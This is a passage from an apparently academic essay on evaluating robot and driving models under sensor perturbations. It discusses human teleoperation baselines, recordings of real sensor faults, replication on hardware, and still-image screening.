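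When the explanation changed, the path changed about five times as much on average as when it stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose using changed explanations as a warning signal. However, they count an explanation as changed if a single word differs, and the model generates its words partly at random. They conclude that random variation played no part because they used the same random seed for clean and perturbed pictures. But a tiny shift in the probabilities can make the same seed produce a different word, which may then change the rest of the explanation and the path.

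The weakest noise made almost no difference to accuracy, yet it changed nearly a fifth of the explanations. This suggests the model may often assign almost equal probability to several answers. Running the model on the clean pictures with several seeds would show how much its output varies without any perturbation.

The scenes were recordings, so a bad prediction never changed the next picture, and steering errors could not build up or be corrected. The small average error in heavy fog therefore can't show whether a vehicle would stay on the road.

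### Letting people operate the robot

Having people do the robot's task through the robot's own sensors gives a more informative human baseline. The operator cannot see the robot directly and controls the arm or vehicle remotely, using the same perturbed video. NIST's eye charts for rescue robots already test what people can see through the robot's camera and screen, but a task such as lifting a cup also tests whether the video shows the cup's handle, its distance and the moment of contact. Many robotics laboratories have the equipment because they record people operating robots to produce training data.

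The comparison needs clean runs from the same operators because the controls and connection can also affect their performance. Controls can be awkward, and people who operate an arm over a delayed connection tend to move a little, then stop and wait for the picture to catch up. If operators completed 90% of the kitchen tasks in RoboCasa-Shift with clean video and 84% with the middle level of blur, the blur would have lowered their success rate by 6 percentage points, whereas it lowered the control program's by 51. That would be strong evidence that the blurred pictures still contained enough information and that the program failed to use it.

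If the operators fell from 90% to 25%, the program's failure would be much easier to excuse. The drop wouldn't prove the task impossible, since a machine may be able to use patterns that people can't see. If the operators managed only 30% with clean video, the experiment would mostly show that they needed better controls or more practice.

Operators need the same information as the program. If the program receives depth readings and the arm's joint angles, the screen has to show them in a usable form. Operators should also have the same time limit as the program, or they may succeed by waiting for a clear frame. The tester should record collisions, dropped objects and abrupt movements, so that a slow, safe success does not count the same as a lucky one.

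### Recordings of real faults and tests on hardware

Testers can use recordings from faulty sensors to check whether a perturbation leads to realistic mistakes in a robot's actions. The tester mounts a clean camera next to a dirty one, or a laser scanner next to a depth camera that faces a glass door, and drives the robot by remote control. The tester then runs the control program on both recordings. If the program would have stopped the robot at the door using the scanner's distances but driven on using the depth camera's, the tester has found a dangerous fault.

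The tester can then run the program on the synthetic fault and see whether it makes the same mistake in the same place. Like the driving scenes, these recordings are limited because the robot in them does not follow the program's commands. To let errors build up, the tester has to use a real robot or reproduce the fault in a simulator, for instance by removing depth readings wherever the simulated room has glass.

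Jiang and colleagues repeated part of NavTrust with a wheeled robot in a laboratory. With clean pictures, both programs reached the goal in 25 steps. In noisy low light, Uni-NaVid, which uses only colour pictures, failed, while ETPNav arrived after 50 steps. With randomly blacked-out frames, Uni-NaVid failed again and ETPNav needed 52. This matches the finding from simulation that depth helps when colour fails. But Jiang and colleagues do not say how many times they ran each condition, so the step counts could reflect single lucky or unlucky runs.

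Lee and colleagues give clearer numbers for their robot arm. They ran 20 trials for each of three tasks under four conditions. Two conditions added computed blur or fog to the camera video. The other two were physical changes, switching off the lights and covering the overhead camera with a mesh. Without retraining during the run, the program completed on average 46% of the task under the computed changes and 51% under the physical ones. With retraining, the figures rose to 61% and 62%. The similar gains suggest that the benefit of retraining does not depend on the perturbation being synthetic. They do not show that synthetic fog has the same effect as real fog, because the trials did not include real fog.

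Few teams can repeat every simulated test on hardware, so it matters which ones they repeat. Suppose a team has run 600 perturbed trials in simulation, half of which failed, and can repeat 60 of them on a rover. It draws 30 failures and 30 successes at random. On the rover, 27 of the 30 failures fail again, and 6 of the 30 successes fail for the first time. Simulation and hardware therefore agree in 85% of the repeated trials, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

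The six unexpected failures are the most valuable result, because they reveal dangers that the simulation missed. The team repeated only 30 simulated successes on the rover, so the true rate of such failures could be from about 10% to 37%. If it had repeated only simulated failures, to confirm the weaknesses it had found, it would have seen 90% agreement and missed these failures. The team also needs some clean runs on the rover, because a loose wheel can cause failures that have nothing to do with the perturbation.

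### Still images as a cheap filter

Checking still images is useful despite these limits. If five people look at 50 frames for five seconds each, one perturbation setting takes about 21 minutes of their combined time. On a robot arm, 20 trials of each of three tasks would take two hours at two minutes a trial, and someone would have to put the objects back after each trial. It makes sense to use still images to find a black picture, a misplaced sky or a blur that hides the whole cup before running the robot.

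Such a filter should flag settings for a closer look instead of deleting them. The randomly blacked-out frames in NavTrust would fail any test that judges frames one at a time, but they imitate a real camera fault, and testers can expect a robot to keep working despite them. If a setting hides the object from observers in every frame, testers can still use it to check whether the robot stops safely, but they should not expect the robot to finish the task.

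The filter would be more useful, with almost no extra work, if observers clicked on the spot where the robot's finger should go instead of naming the cup. In the example, the finger has 2.5 pixels to spare on each side. If people's clicks on the sharp picture scatter around the middle of the opening with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, about 99% fall within that margin. If the blur increases the scatter to 6 pixels, only about 32% do, even though the same observers might still name the cup correctly every time.
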